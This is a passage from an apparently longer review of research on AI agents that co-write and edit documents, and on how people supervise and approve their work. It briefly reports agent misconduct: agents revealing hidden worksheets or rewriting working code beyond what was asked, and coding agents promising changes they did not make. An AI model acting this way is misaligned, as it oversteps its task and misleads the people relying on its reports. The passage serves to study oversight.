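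### Agents that comment but never edit

To study what happens when a group shares its agents openly, Lehmann and colleagues built a text editor in which co-writers could create agents together. They gave it to 30 people in 14 teams for a week. Most were university staff or students who already knew each other. The teams worked on their own projects, or on an essay about AI if they had none.

A user created an agent by filling in a sort of CV, with a role, expertise and skills, or by writing free-form notes. Everyone on the team could see, use and change every agent. There were two ways to give an agent work:

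1. A user could select a passage, write a comment and tag the agent, which replied in the same thread.
2. A user could add a task to a shared list, such as checking the whole document for unclear sentences. The agent then chose passages and attached a comment to each. Users could start these tasks by hand or have them start automatically, for instance when everyone had gone offline.

In both cases, the agent could only comment. A person had to insert its suggestion and approve the change.

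The teams made 39 agents. In interviews, members of all but two teams said they regarded each agent as belonging to its creator. Some wanted an agent to keep behaving as they had set it up, and one said of a partner's agents, "I considered his agents to be him." Team members were much more relaxed about using each other's agents and about accepting or deleting the suggestions. The table shows how often the person who acted on something had also created it. It excludes one team because the system failed to record its activity.

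| Action | Number of times | Share by the creator |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an agent's profile | 11 | 91% |
| Starting a listed task by hand | 113 | 85% |
| Accepting an agent's reply to a person's comment | 136 | 65% |

In about a third of cases, somebody other than the commenter accepted the agent's suggestions (last row), which supports the idea that the suggestions became common property. The middle row supports it less well, because people said they were happy to share tasks but mostly ran their own.

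Some teams used agents to coordinate. One participant had an agent summarise what had happened while everyone was away. Another, who had split the sections with a partner, read the partner's text and asked an agent to write something related for their own section. But one participant, on a video call with a partner, felt they were dealing more with the agents than with the partner.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the teams treated the agents as tools rather than as team members. People gave the agents familiar jobs such as checking grammar, decided for themselves what to accept, and preferred to start tasks by hand.

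### How far the design produced that result

An assistant that can only comment and wait for somebody to press a button is likely to seem like a tool. Lehmann and colleagues chose this limit because of research on how people take edits as criticism. We therefore can't learn from their study whether co-writers would defend a passage against an agent that edited it directly, or come to trust such an agent with it.

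The design explains less of why people left each other's agents alone, since the software let anyone change any profile. It may still have discouraged edits, because the form resembled a personal CV and users could make their own agent if a colleague's didn't suit them. Eleven changes in a week are too few to show a settled habit, though the interviews also suggest one.

The main way teams could give agents more independence was to let tasks start automatically, but they did so for only 7 of 67 tasks. Several people feared changes they hadn't seen, and one explained, "I merge and I control it." The automatic tasks also worked poorly. Agents scattered long comments across the document, and users sometimes didn't notice the results until days later. Agents posted 376 comments while running tasks, but users accepted only 16 suggestions from comments that agents had placed themselves. The system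 used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so we can't tell how much people objected to an agent taking initiative and how much to this one's poor judgement. The study didn't compare the system with another design, and a week is a short time for a team to develop new habits.

*DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people will accept more initiative from AI agents if it is easier to manage. The system adds a team of agents to Notion, a document editor. The agents watch for changes and can start a discussion among themselves when they see a problem. The discussion appears beside the relevant passage with a short preview of its participants and topic, so the user can ignore it or join in. When a question depends on the user's preferences, the agents ask the user. If the user likes an idea, the system adapts it to the surrounding text and inserts it.

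In the experiment, 20 people improved partly written plans for events. Each used both DocuTeam and a more conventional version, in which the agents appeared in a side panel and the user had to start and steer the discussions. With DocuTeam, people sent 46% fewer messages to steer the agents and made 39% more changes to the document. Independent raters judged the resulting plans more novel, relevant and specific. Reported mental effort did not differ significantly, apparently because DocuTeam gave people more to read but less to organise.

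The two studies differ in too many ways for us to credit the interface alone. In both, a person decided what went into the text, but in DocuTeam that person had no co-writers to consider. If the clinical lead used DocuTeam on the guideline, the agents might start a discussion about the lawyer's paragraph, and the clinical lead could accept their idea without the lawyer seeing it. Someone working alone may welcome 39% more changes, but in the guideline project three other people would have to read them.

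## Keeping documents accurate and up to date

In week nine, the editor asks the agent to arrange the guideline's dose table by ward instead of by drug. The agent does this but accidentally changes one limit from 5 to 50 millilitres an hour. That afternoon, the four parties agree at the end of a phone call that the guideline should no longer cover children's wards, but nobody writes it down.

The document now has two faults. The wrong limit is damage, since an edit changed something nobody had asked to change. The text about children is drift. It is exactly as the parties left it, but they no longer want it. The editor can find the damage by comparing the document with last week's version, but not the drift, because the text about children hasn't changed.

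### Versions, owners and logs

People guard against damage mainly by keeping old versions. Programmers save each set of changes as a "commit" with a short note about its purpose, and many word processors keep a similar history automatically. Software can show the differences between two versions, called a diff, with deletions crossed out and additions highlighted, so a reviewer only has to read what changed. Diffs work badly for the dose table because almost every line has moved, so somebody has to check each limit against the old table or have a program do it.

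A document also needs a named owner who keeps it up to date. Co-writers tend to leave a passage to whoever wrote it, but that person may not realise they are also supposed to revise it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that the header of its automated reviewer gave the wrong number of rules, and that its catalogue gave three inconsistent counts of its own contents.

The usual precaution against drift is a decision log, a dated list of what the group has decided. A useful entry gives the reason for the decision, the people who agreed to it and any earlier decision it replaces. Anyone who later wonders why the guideline omits children's wards can look up the reason in the log.

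Somebody then has to find every passage that the decision affects. Software engineers call this impact analysis, and they do it before they change a program. Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues point out in *Semantic Commit* (2025) that writers of ordinary prose have no comparable tool. A novelist who turns a lunch into a dinner can't easily tell whether the change contradicts something hundreds of pages later.

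### Making an edit and reversing it

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers released DELEGATE-52, a large test of how much models damage documents when they edit them repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes 310 work environments in 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document and 5 to 10 editing tasks.

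The researchers made each task reversible so that they didn't have to write a correct answer for it. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Ten of these round trips in a row simulate 20 interactions with a user.

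A separate program for each field scores the final document by how closely its meaning matches the original. Changing 200 grams of butter in a recipe to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score sharply.

After 20 interactions, the 19 models had lost half of the content on average. The three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, kept 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5%, an average loss of about 25%. These losses include content that is still present but wrong. Such errors were the main problem for the leading models and are probably harder to notice than a missing paragraph. Python programs were the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly. Even Gemini kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

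### How the damage builds up

A model that keeps a share *r* of the content in each round trip keeps *r*ⁿ after *n* round trips. Gemini kept 96.8% after the first round trip. At that rate it would have kept about 72% (0.968¹⁰) after ten, but it kept more than that.

| Interactions | Predicted at a constant rate | Kept by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 6 | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 86.6% |
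| 14 | 79.6% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 72.2% | 80.9% |

One likely reason is that some documents are much easier to damage than others. If four fifths of the documents survive every round trip intact and the rest keep 84% each time, the average after one round trip is again 96.8%. After ten, the fragile documents are down to about 17% but the others are still intact, so the average is about 83%. Most environments also had fewer than ten tasks, so the later round trips repeated earlier ones and may have caused less new damage.

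The damage also tended to come from large, sudden failures. About 80% of the total loss came from round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points at once. With Gemini, 38% of runs had such a failure within 20 interactions, or roughly one failure in every 20 round trips. An editor who spot-checked every fifth edit would probably miss most of these failures.

A short trial is also a poor guide to long-term reliability. GPT 5's score fell from 91.5% after two interactions to 48.3% after 20, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 91.1% to 64.1%.

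### Tools, length and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions for some of the models. The table shows the share of content that GPT 5.4 kept.

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| With tools for handling files and running code | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Without irrelevant documents | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Documents of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
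| Documents of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

All four of the models tested with tools did worse with them than without, by an average of six points, even though a model that can search and replace doesn't have to retype the whole document. The tasks required judgement as well as computation, so a short program could rarely do the whole job, and the models often rewrote the files anyway. They also had more text to process when they used tools.

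In the standard test, each model also received documents on related subjects that it didn't need. Removing them made little difference at first, but by the end it raised GPT 5.4's score by about six points. Document length had a larger effect. A 40-page guideline would probably be about 20,000 tokens, twice the length of the longest documents in this comparison, so the editor would be wise to give the agent one chapter at a time and only the files it needs.

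Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test. The tools were basic and nobody checked the work between steps, whereas commercial products can add checks that limit the damage. The main results also compare the models only with each other, so we don't know how much of the same ledger an accountant would lose by splitting and merging it. However, the scores may be slightly too high, because the models carried out only part of the instruction in about one edit in six, and a partial edit is easier to reverse.

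The 25% loss is for the leading models of April 2026. OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the previous 16 months, so later models probably do better.

### Changing too little or too much

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, September 2026) introduces OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks involving ordinary spreadsheets, presentations and text documents, and tests newer systems on it. In one task, the agent has to correct California's electricity total for January in a spreadsheet and update the slides that use it. The agent changes too little if it corrects only the spreadsheet, and too much if it also alters the raw records.

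Wu and Wu tested WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Sol. Codex passed 42 of the 50 easy tasks and 44 of the 70 medium ones, but all three products failed all 50 hard tasks. Each hard task involved a linked spreadsheet, presentation and text document, along with evidence about which changes had approval. Codex delivered valid files for 49 of the 50. It averaged 44 points out of 100 for making the right changes and 80 for leaving everything else alone. One mistake was enough to fail a task, so many of the failed files may still have been useful.

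In all eight easy tasks that Codex failed, it made the requested edit correctly but also revealed a hidden worksheet. This is often harmless, but the hospital might have hidden a sheet because it contains patients' names.

Other edits were correct only locally. WorkBuddy replaced a formula for an average with its current result, which will be wrong as soon as the data changes. In another file, it changed the definition of a late flight to one delayed by at least 15 minutes but left a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late listed as on time. A program graded all the edits and may have rejected some that a person would accept. The three products also didn't run under matched conditions, so the test is a poor basis for ranking them.

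### Finding the sentences that depend on a number

Changing one fact can make other sentences wrong, even if they don't mention that fact. If the pharmacist halves the maximum rate for a drug, a sentence in another chapter that describes the usual dose as "well below the limit" may no longer be true. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether models find such sentences in artificial research papers. In one paper, the number of documents in a dataset drops from 215 to 80, so the phrases "medium-scale" and "a few hundred items" also have to change.

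Models updated nearly all the sentences that repeated the old number. The best of five systems updated about 70% of the sentences whose connection to the number was only implied, and the worst updated about 15%. The problem is probably common in real papers too, since Kruthof found qualitative claims that depended on a number in 74 of 199 recent papers.

An agent that works on one chapter at a time to avoid damage is especially likely to miss such sentences elsewhere. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, offer a way round this. Their system works as follows:

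1. A model reads the document once and maps which parts refer to each other, rely on each other or discuss related subjects.
2. When a user requests an edit, the system gives the editing model the target passage, the parts it relies on and the parts that rely on it.
3. After the edit, the system checks whether references still work and whether the terms still match.
4. It then updates the map.

Across six models, this raised the average consistency score to 76%, from 57% when the model was given the whole document and could change only the target section. It also used slightly less text per edit. However, the score mainly measured cross-references and document structure, which the system itself checks, so the system may help less with a phrase like "well below the limit". The model that draws the map can also miss a link, so the guideline's parties could add some, such as the one between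 the dose table and the lawyer's chapter on accidents.

### Limits on what an edit may touch

Software can check each of an agent's edits before accepting it, to prevent the agent from changing too much. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to change a paper's title while a co-author revises another section of the same file. If the agent then saves the whole file as it first read it, with only the title changed, it erases the co-author's revision.

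One system starts by writing a contract for the edit. The contract specifies the version of the document, the files the agent may change, the maximum number of lines it may alter and the exact passages it must keep. The software rejects any edit that breaks the contract or started from an old version.

Chen and colleagues planted faults in the edits to see which would get through. Git, the version-control program most programmers use, merged the agent's changes with other people's without a conflict in 176 of 180 runs, but it let in 123 of the planted faults. Git detects overlapping changes, so it can't catch an unwanted change, such as a deleted citation, that doesn't overlap with another. The runs with contracts let in no planted faults. Agents completed 84% to 89% of those tasks, so the contracts didn't prevent much legitimate work.

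The agents used small models and made small edits, and the contracts can't be used to check whether a sentence is true. Still, a similar contract for the guideline could allow the agent to rearrange the dose table only if every drug's limit stayed the same, which would have blocked the change from 5 to 50.

### Finding what a new decision affects

Once somebody records the decision about children's wards, an agent can help find the text that conflicts with it. Vaithilingam and colleagues built an interface that does this for what they call an intent specification, a readable list of goals, rules and preferences that guides an AI system. When the user enters a new item, such as an extra feature for a game about squirrels, the system searches the list for items that may conflict with it and shades them darker or lighter according to how serious the conflict seems. It can also suggest revisions,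 which the user accepts or rejects.

Twelve people used this system and ChatGPT Canvas, an editor in which the model revises a document on request, to update game design documents and lists of facts for an AI assistant to remember. Half of them first had the new system flag conflicts without changing anything, then dealt with the conflicts one by one, although they could have asked it to revise the whole list at once. The participants did not report a significantly higher workload than with Canvas, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

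Flagging the conflicts first would work well for the guideline, because the parties could see what the agent had found before it rewrote anything. If the agent were told about the decision on children's wards, it might flag a section on newborn babies and a column of doses by body weight. The clinical lead could then object that thin adults need the column too. If the agent delivered only a revised guideline, the clinical lead might not notice that the column was gone.

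### Agents that rely on old instructions

An agent can also spread drift if its own instructions are out of date. Coding agents usually begin by reading a context file, often called AGENTS.md, which contains a project's instructions and sometimes an overview. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help by running four agents on 300 tasks from popular software projects and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known ones.

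Files generated by models lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could be due to chance, but the files increased the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to test and explore more, but the overviews didn't help. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend including only instructions that the agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. The guideline's agent doesn't need a summary of chapters it can read, but somebody should tell it that the charity never criticises a manufacturer by name.

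A short file also has fewer lines that can go out of date. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran a program on the instruction files of 356 randomly chosen projects. It flagged possible references to code that no longer existed in 23% of the projects.

When old instructions conflict with the work, agents tend to follow the instructions. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested this on 40 small projects, each with an instruction file that prescribed one convention and existing code that all used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

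Xu and Wu trace this to the way agents receive information. The software presents the file to the model as an instruction and the code as information, and developers train models to prioritize instructions so that they don't obey malicious text hidden in a document. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the file and to report the conflict, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4% to 91%, and the agents reported conflicts in every run.

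In these projects, the file was always the outdated source. For the guideline, the log might contain the new decision about children's wards while the chapters still reflect the old one. Telling the agent to trust the existing text would then preserve the mistake. A better rule would be to follow the most recent recorded decision and report the conflict.

Agents may also work around an outdated instruction without fixing it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real instructions that had gone out of date, including a command to run tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 runs. They fixed the bug they were working on in nearly every run, so someone who looked only at the results would not have noticed a problem. But in 19 of 40 runs with the old command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check ran no tests.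 No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would run into the same problem.

Outdated notes can also pass from one agent to another. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave sub-agents (agents that another agent starts for part of a job) enough evidence to work out the answer. Some also received a note with a correct earlier conclusion, along with up to 32 copies of an outdated note. With 32 copies, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (a measure of model size) was 19 percentage points less accurate than with the evidence alone. Models with 4 billion or more parameters did better than with the evidence alone, because they used the correct note and mostly ignored the outdated ones.

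When the researchers removed the correct note, however, all four models chose the outdated answer in 69% to 97% of cases, even though the evidence contradicted it. These models were small, so the figures may not apply to the much larger ones in commercial agents. Passing on only the current conclusion was the safest arrangement in the experiments.

This is a problem for decision logs, which keep old decisions so that people can see why the group changed its mind. The group could keep the full log for its own use and give the agent a short list of current decisions. The agent would check the full log only when somebody proposed a change, to see whether the group had already rejected it.

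### Decisions nobody wrote down

An agent that reads the whole guideline can find two chapters with different lists of high-risk drugs, or a section that contradicts the log, but it can't find the decision about children's wards if that decision is recorded only in four people's memory of a phone call. In that case, the chapters agree with each other and with the specification, but all of them are out of date. The same thing happened in Lindley and colleagues' shared workspace, where the written goals fell behind the team's thinking.

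The editing tests described here don't cover this problem, because somebody always tells the system what has changed. The system then has to make the change without damaging anything else, or find its consequences. An agent could get a perfect score on all of these tests and still go on polishing the section on newborn babies.

Some unrecorded decisions can be inferred from what people do. If a project drops children's wards from a clinical guideline without recording the decision, the clinical lead might stop answering questions about children, or the sponsor might cancel a meeting with a children's hospital. An agent with access to their messages could notice this and ask whether the guideline still covers children's wards. It shouldn't delete the section on children without confirmation, since the clinical lead may just be busy.

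A simpler remedy is for the agent to ask at the end of every call what the parties decided, draft the log entry and list the passages the decision would affect. This would catch the decision about children's wards, but not a change of mind that nobody has noticed. Over nine weeks, the clinical lead may have come to regard many more drugs as high-risk without deciding to extend the list. The same could happen to a clinical lead working alone, with no colleague to point it out. If the agent asks whether anything has changed, the clinical lead will probably say no. The agent would do better to show them a drug they left off the list in week two and ask whether they would leave it off today.

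## Approving the work and answering for it

In week ten, the agent sends the finished guideline to all four parties, and the clinical lead approves the dose table. The others then know that someone qualified has checked the limits. The approval also commits the hospital, which can't later claim it never agreed to them. If a nurse follows the table and a patient is hurt, everyone knows who has to explain the limit.

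An agent might check every limit against the manufacturers' manuals, perhaps more reliably than a tired doctor. But neither an agent nor a person can commit the hospital without its authority. A retired professor's signature wouldn't bind the hospital, even if the professor knew more about pumps than anyone on the staff.

The hospital could give an agent some authority to sign. Companies already let software reorder stock within a budget, and they have to pay for whatever it orders. The hospital might likewise agree to take responsibility for any spelling correction the agent approves. The agent can't take that responsibility itself, because it has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. Somebody must therefore agree to answer for the result, but that person need not have read every line, so the charity can put its name on the guideline even if the sponsor skipped page 31.

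*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which discusses agents in small and medium-sized companies, divides office work between agents and departments. An agent may prepare an invoice check or draft a reply to a customer, but the finance department is responsible for the payment and the service department for the customer relationship.

If the clinical lead wrote the guideline alone, nobody would have to collect four approvals, but hospitals would still want to know who took responsibility for the doses. The clinical lead would also be approving their own work.

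### What product managers delegate

Product managers answer for what goes into a piece of software. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) studied which tasks these managers give to AI. They emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one division of Microsoft, and 885 answered. Of these, 731 also let the researchers see data on their jobs and their use of AI tools, and 15 gave interviews.

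Among those who didn't manage other people, 62% used generative AI daily or almost daily. People who reported more use tended to have more activity in the logs, though the correlation was only 0.37. They used it mostly for documents.

| Task | Share using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or refining documents | 73% |
| Summarising documents | 52% |
| Brainstorming | 35% |
| Writing emails and other external messages | 33% |
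| User research or data analysis | 22% |
| Building prototypes and writing code | 12% |
| Learning a new skill | 9% |

In this group, 81% said AI often saved them time and 72% said it improved their work, but 56% said their work took no less effort. Most of those who managed staff used it to help with performance reviews, for example to find patterns in colleagues' feedback. So people use AI on tasks with serious consequences, at least when they make the final judgement.

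Participants in a study by Ulloa and colleagues readily handed over formatting and meeting notes to AI, but were more reluctant to hand over specifications. The study sorts their reasons into identity, accountability, and personal and social dynamics. A former journalist didn't want AI to dilute their own voice. Another participant let AI write a newsletter but remained accountable for it, because "it's posted under my name". A third said that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors". Some participants held back because teammates disliked AI, while others felt that the company gave them no choice but to use it. One had to spend a lot of time improving work that colleagues had generated with AI and not revised.

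We can separate reasons of capability from reasons of accountability by imagining a model that never makes a mistake. Such a model would remove the barrier for the 47% who named poor quality or inaccuracy, but the 14% who named unclear rules on privacy and security would still need clearer rules from their employer.

The newsletter is harder to classify because a perfect model would remove the risk of embarrassment, but the participant's name would still be on it. Some of what people call accountability is therefore a fear of errors, and will probably fade as models improve. A specification also commits engineers to months of work, so even a flawless draft needs approval from someone with the authority to make that commitment. The former journalist might also go on writing, because even a perfect model's writing would not be their own voice.

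The study doesn't show how common each reason is, because the researchers identified the reasons by reading comments and interviews and didn't count how often each came up. Only 17% of those invited took part, all at a company that sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them. The participants were describing the models of spring 2025.

### The ironies of automation

Whoever still has to approve the work must be able to tell good work from bad, and automation can make that harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, with examples from process plants and aircraft. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operators remain responsible for the rest, which is usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

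Operators lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may become inexperienced again. But taking over requires more skill than usual, because operators do it when something out of the ordinary has gone wrong. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving.

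Watching for rare faults is difficult. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

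Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a computer is used because it makes decisions better than the operator, yet the operator has to judge those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task", because the operator can't check the decisions in detail and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

The loss of skill matters more here than the half-hour limit, because the clinical lead can put a document down and read it again tomorrow. If the agent drafts every edition for ten years, the next clinical lead may never have worked out a dose table. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The clinical lead could do something similar by working out five limits from the original sources before looking at the agent's.

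### What a supervisor needs from an agent

Supervising a colleague is easier partly because a good colleague helps. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, repair misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. In an army exercise, a brigade commander wasn't sure whether a staff officer had noticed an important change on a shared display and phoned to check.

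Automation often gives no such help. When ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot can compensate without alerting the crew. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot reaches its limit, and then have to take over a plane that is already hard to control. A simple alarm tends to go off too early or too late.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) reduces most of the ten challenges to three requirements that designers can work with. Johnson and colleagues were designing robots, but the requirements also suit an agent that drafts text.

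| Requirement | Challenges from Klein and colleagues | Example in the guideline project |
|---|---|---|
| Observability: each side can see and interpret what matters about the other's situation | Showing one's status and intentions; interpreting signals; managing attention | The agent marks three limits on which its sources disagree |
| Predictability: each side can rely on the other's actions when planning its own | Keeping the Basic Compact; understanding teammates' intentions; acting predictably | The agent never changes an approved table without asking for a new approval |
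| Directability: each side can influence what the other does | Taking direction; negotiating goals | The clinical lead can forbid the use of an old manual, and the agent can object |

The other two challenges are to plan collaboratively and to limit the effort spent on coordination. Johnson and colleagues warn against maximising any of the three requirements, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. An agent that explained every minor detail would make the three doubtful limits harder to find.

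They also distinguish help that a teammate needs from help that is merely useful, such as mentioning that it has started to rain. They observe that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle the optional kind. If the agent learned that a manufacturer had recalled a pump, it could tell the editor without waiting to be asked.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact. Today's agents can discuss goals and report problems in ordinary language, which removes part of the difficulty. But the coding agents that promised their partners changes and didn't make them broke the compact. Klein and colleagues also point out that a more adaptable agent may be less predictable. More capable models won't necessarily change that.

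### Reviewing before, during and after

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Before starting, developers restrict the agent, for example by listing files it must never delete. Then they plan with it and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watch it work, perhaps because small pieces finish quickly. One developer found that redirecting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

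The developers talked most about reviewing the result. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on that developer's knowledge of the code. Others found this too slow. Agents produce a lot of code, and reading it is like reading somebody else's handwriting. Each correction may also change other parts, so the developer has to review everything again. Many therefore took shortcuts:

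- They approved the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying of these, because it removes the check where the reviewer is least likely to notice an error. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". The sponsor could likewise read every dose in the guideline, think they all looked right, and miss an error.

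Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Nobody counted the errors that got through, so we don't know how much harm the shortcuts do.

Researchers disagree about whether people should also supervise agents during the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that they must, because reviewers of finished work miss errors and some actions are hard or impossible to reverse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues in effect that constant monitoring defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and places human control before and after the action. The answer probably depends on the action. People can fix a bad draft later, but they can't recall an email sent to 200 hospitals, so the agent should stop for approval just before sending it.

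Too many approval prompts make people careless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the user's review had contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80 cases, approval was automatic. Some users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not how it would affect the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets everything in the script run. The reports cover only problems, so they don't show how much damage approvals prevented.

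*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by users of the agent OpenClaw. Users were content to give instructions beforehand or check the outcome afterwards. They objected when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they couldn't answer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that agents preview what an action will change, and make actions reversible so users don't have to catch every mistake in advance. Most of the developers in that study found supervision demanding even when their workload had fallen.

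### Approving a plan first

Reviewing a plan should take less effort than reviewing the finished work, but people don't always do it well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Their trust in a plan matched its quality only half the time, by a strict test that counted a plan as good only if it was complete in every detail. Letting people edit the plans made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and had no significant effect on their general trust in the assistant.

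Better tools may encourage people to spend more time on review. Developers using *Waypoint* (2026), a system for commenting on and editing a coding agent's plan, spent 18.0 minutes on review and revision, compared with 8.2 minutes in an ordinary planning mode. They still reviewed only selected parts.

More ways to edit a plan don't guarantee a better one. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people at a research lab repaired faulty plans for a group of agents. Ten preferred to inspect a plan before running it. Participants produced slightly better plans with basic editing tools than with more advanced ones. As the sessions went on, they trusted the system more and checked less, and by the end they were accepting plausible results without verifying them.

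He and colleagues also tested how well a model could revise plans by itself. On a set of maths problems, 84% of the plans gave the right answer when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% did when it saw and rewrote just the faulty part. This rose to 66% when the model saw the whole plan but still rewrote only that part. If the clinical lead comments on one section of the outline, the agent should therefore read the whole outline before changing it.

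A reviewer also needs to see what the agent did at each step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned record of an agent's work. People relied too much on the agent when the record emphasised the overall process over the individual steps. An approved outline has the same weakness. A reviewer can see from it in week two that a chapter on home pumps doesn't belong in the guideline, but not that a limit in the finished table is ten times too high.

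### Forty changes a day

Suppose the charity later publishes a library of guidelines, and its agent makes 40 small edits a day as manuals and drug names change. If each edit takes six minutes to check, the reviewer needs four hours a day to check them all. Checking a random quarter takes one hour, but if 5% of the edits are faulty, the reviewer will miss, on average, 1.5 of the two faulty edits made each day.

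More generally, let *N* be the number of changes, *f* the share that are faulty, *s* the share the reviewer checks and *d* the chance of spotting a fault in a change they check. The average number of faults that go unseen is

*N* × *f* × (1 − *s* × *d*).

The figure of 1.5 assumes that the reviewer spots every fault (*d* = 1). If the reviewer spots only 80% of faults, the figure rises to 1.6, and it would still be 0.4 if the reviewer checked everything.

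The reviewer could do better by choosing which changes to check. If the ten changes that involve doses contain, on average, 1.5 of the two faults, checking those ten takes an hour and leaves 0.5 unseen. A program could also choose the changes. If it flags 80% of the two faulty changes and 10% of the 38 sound ones, the reviewer has 1.6 + 3.8 = 5.4 changes to check.

| Method, with a perfect reviewer | Time per day | Faults unseen per day |
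|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 4 hours | 0 |
| Check a random quarter | 1 hour | 1.5 |
| Check the ten changes to doses | 1 hour | 0.5 |
| Check what the program flags | 32 minutes | 0.4 |

Automated checking becomes more attractive as agents improve. If only one change in 1,000 were faulty, a person would have to read for 100 hours to find it, and by Bainbridge's argument they would probably have stopped paying attention by then.

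The program's advantage depends on its making different mistakes from the agent. If both rely on the same outdated manual, the program might flag only 20% of the faults and leave 1.6 a day unseen, slightly more than the random check. Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm breaks also applies to the program. The reviewer could also check five unflagged changes a day, which would take another half hour. If the program stopped flagging anything, these checks would find a fault about once every four days, by which time roughly seven others would have got through. Planting a few known errors in a test copy each morning would reveal the breakdown sooner.

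Developers can also build checks into the agent's routine. The system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) prompts an agent to look for ambiguities before it carries out a plan, and to ask the user about any that matter. The agent also reviews its results before reporting them if it has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. This review may catch careless mistakes, but an agent that has misread a manual may misread it again when it checks its work.

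*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that agents do much of the checking while people decide whether to accept the code. It acknowledges that a developer might approve a confident but misleading security report, leaving it unclear who was liable. Automated checks can replace much of the reviewer's reading, but someone still has to take responsibility for what the checks miss.

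### Placing responsibility by law or contract

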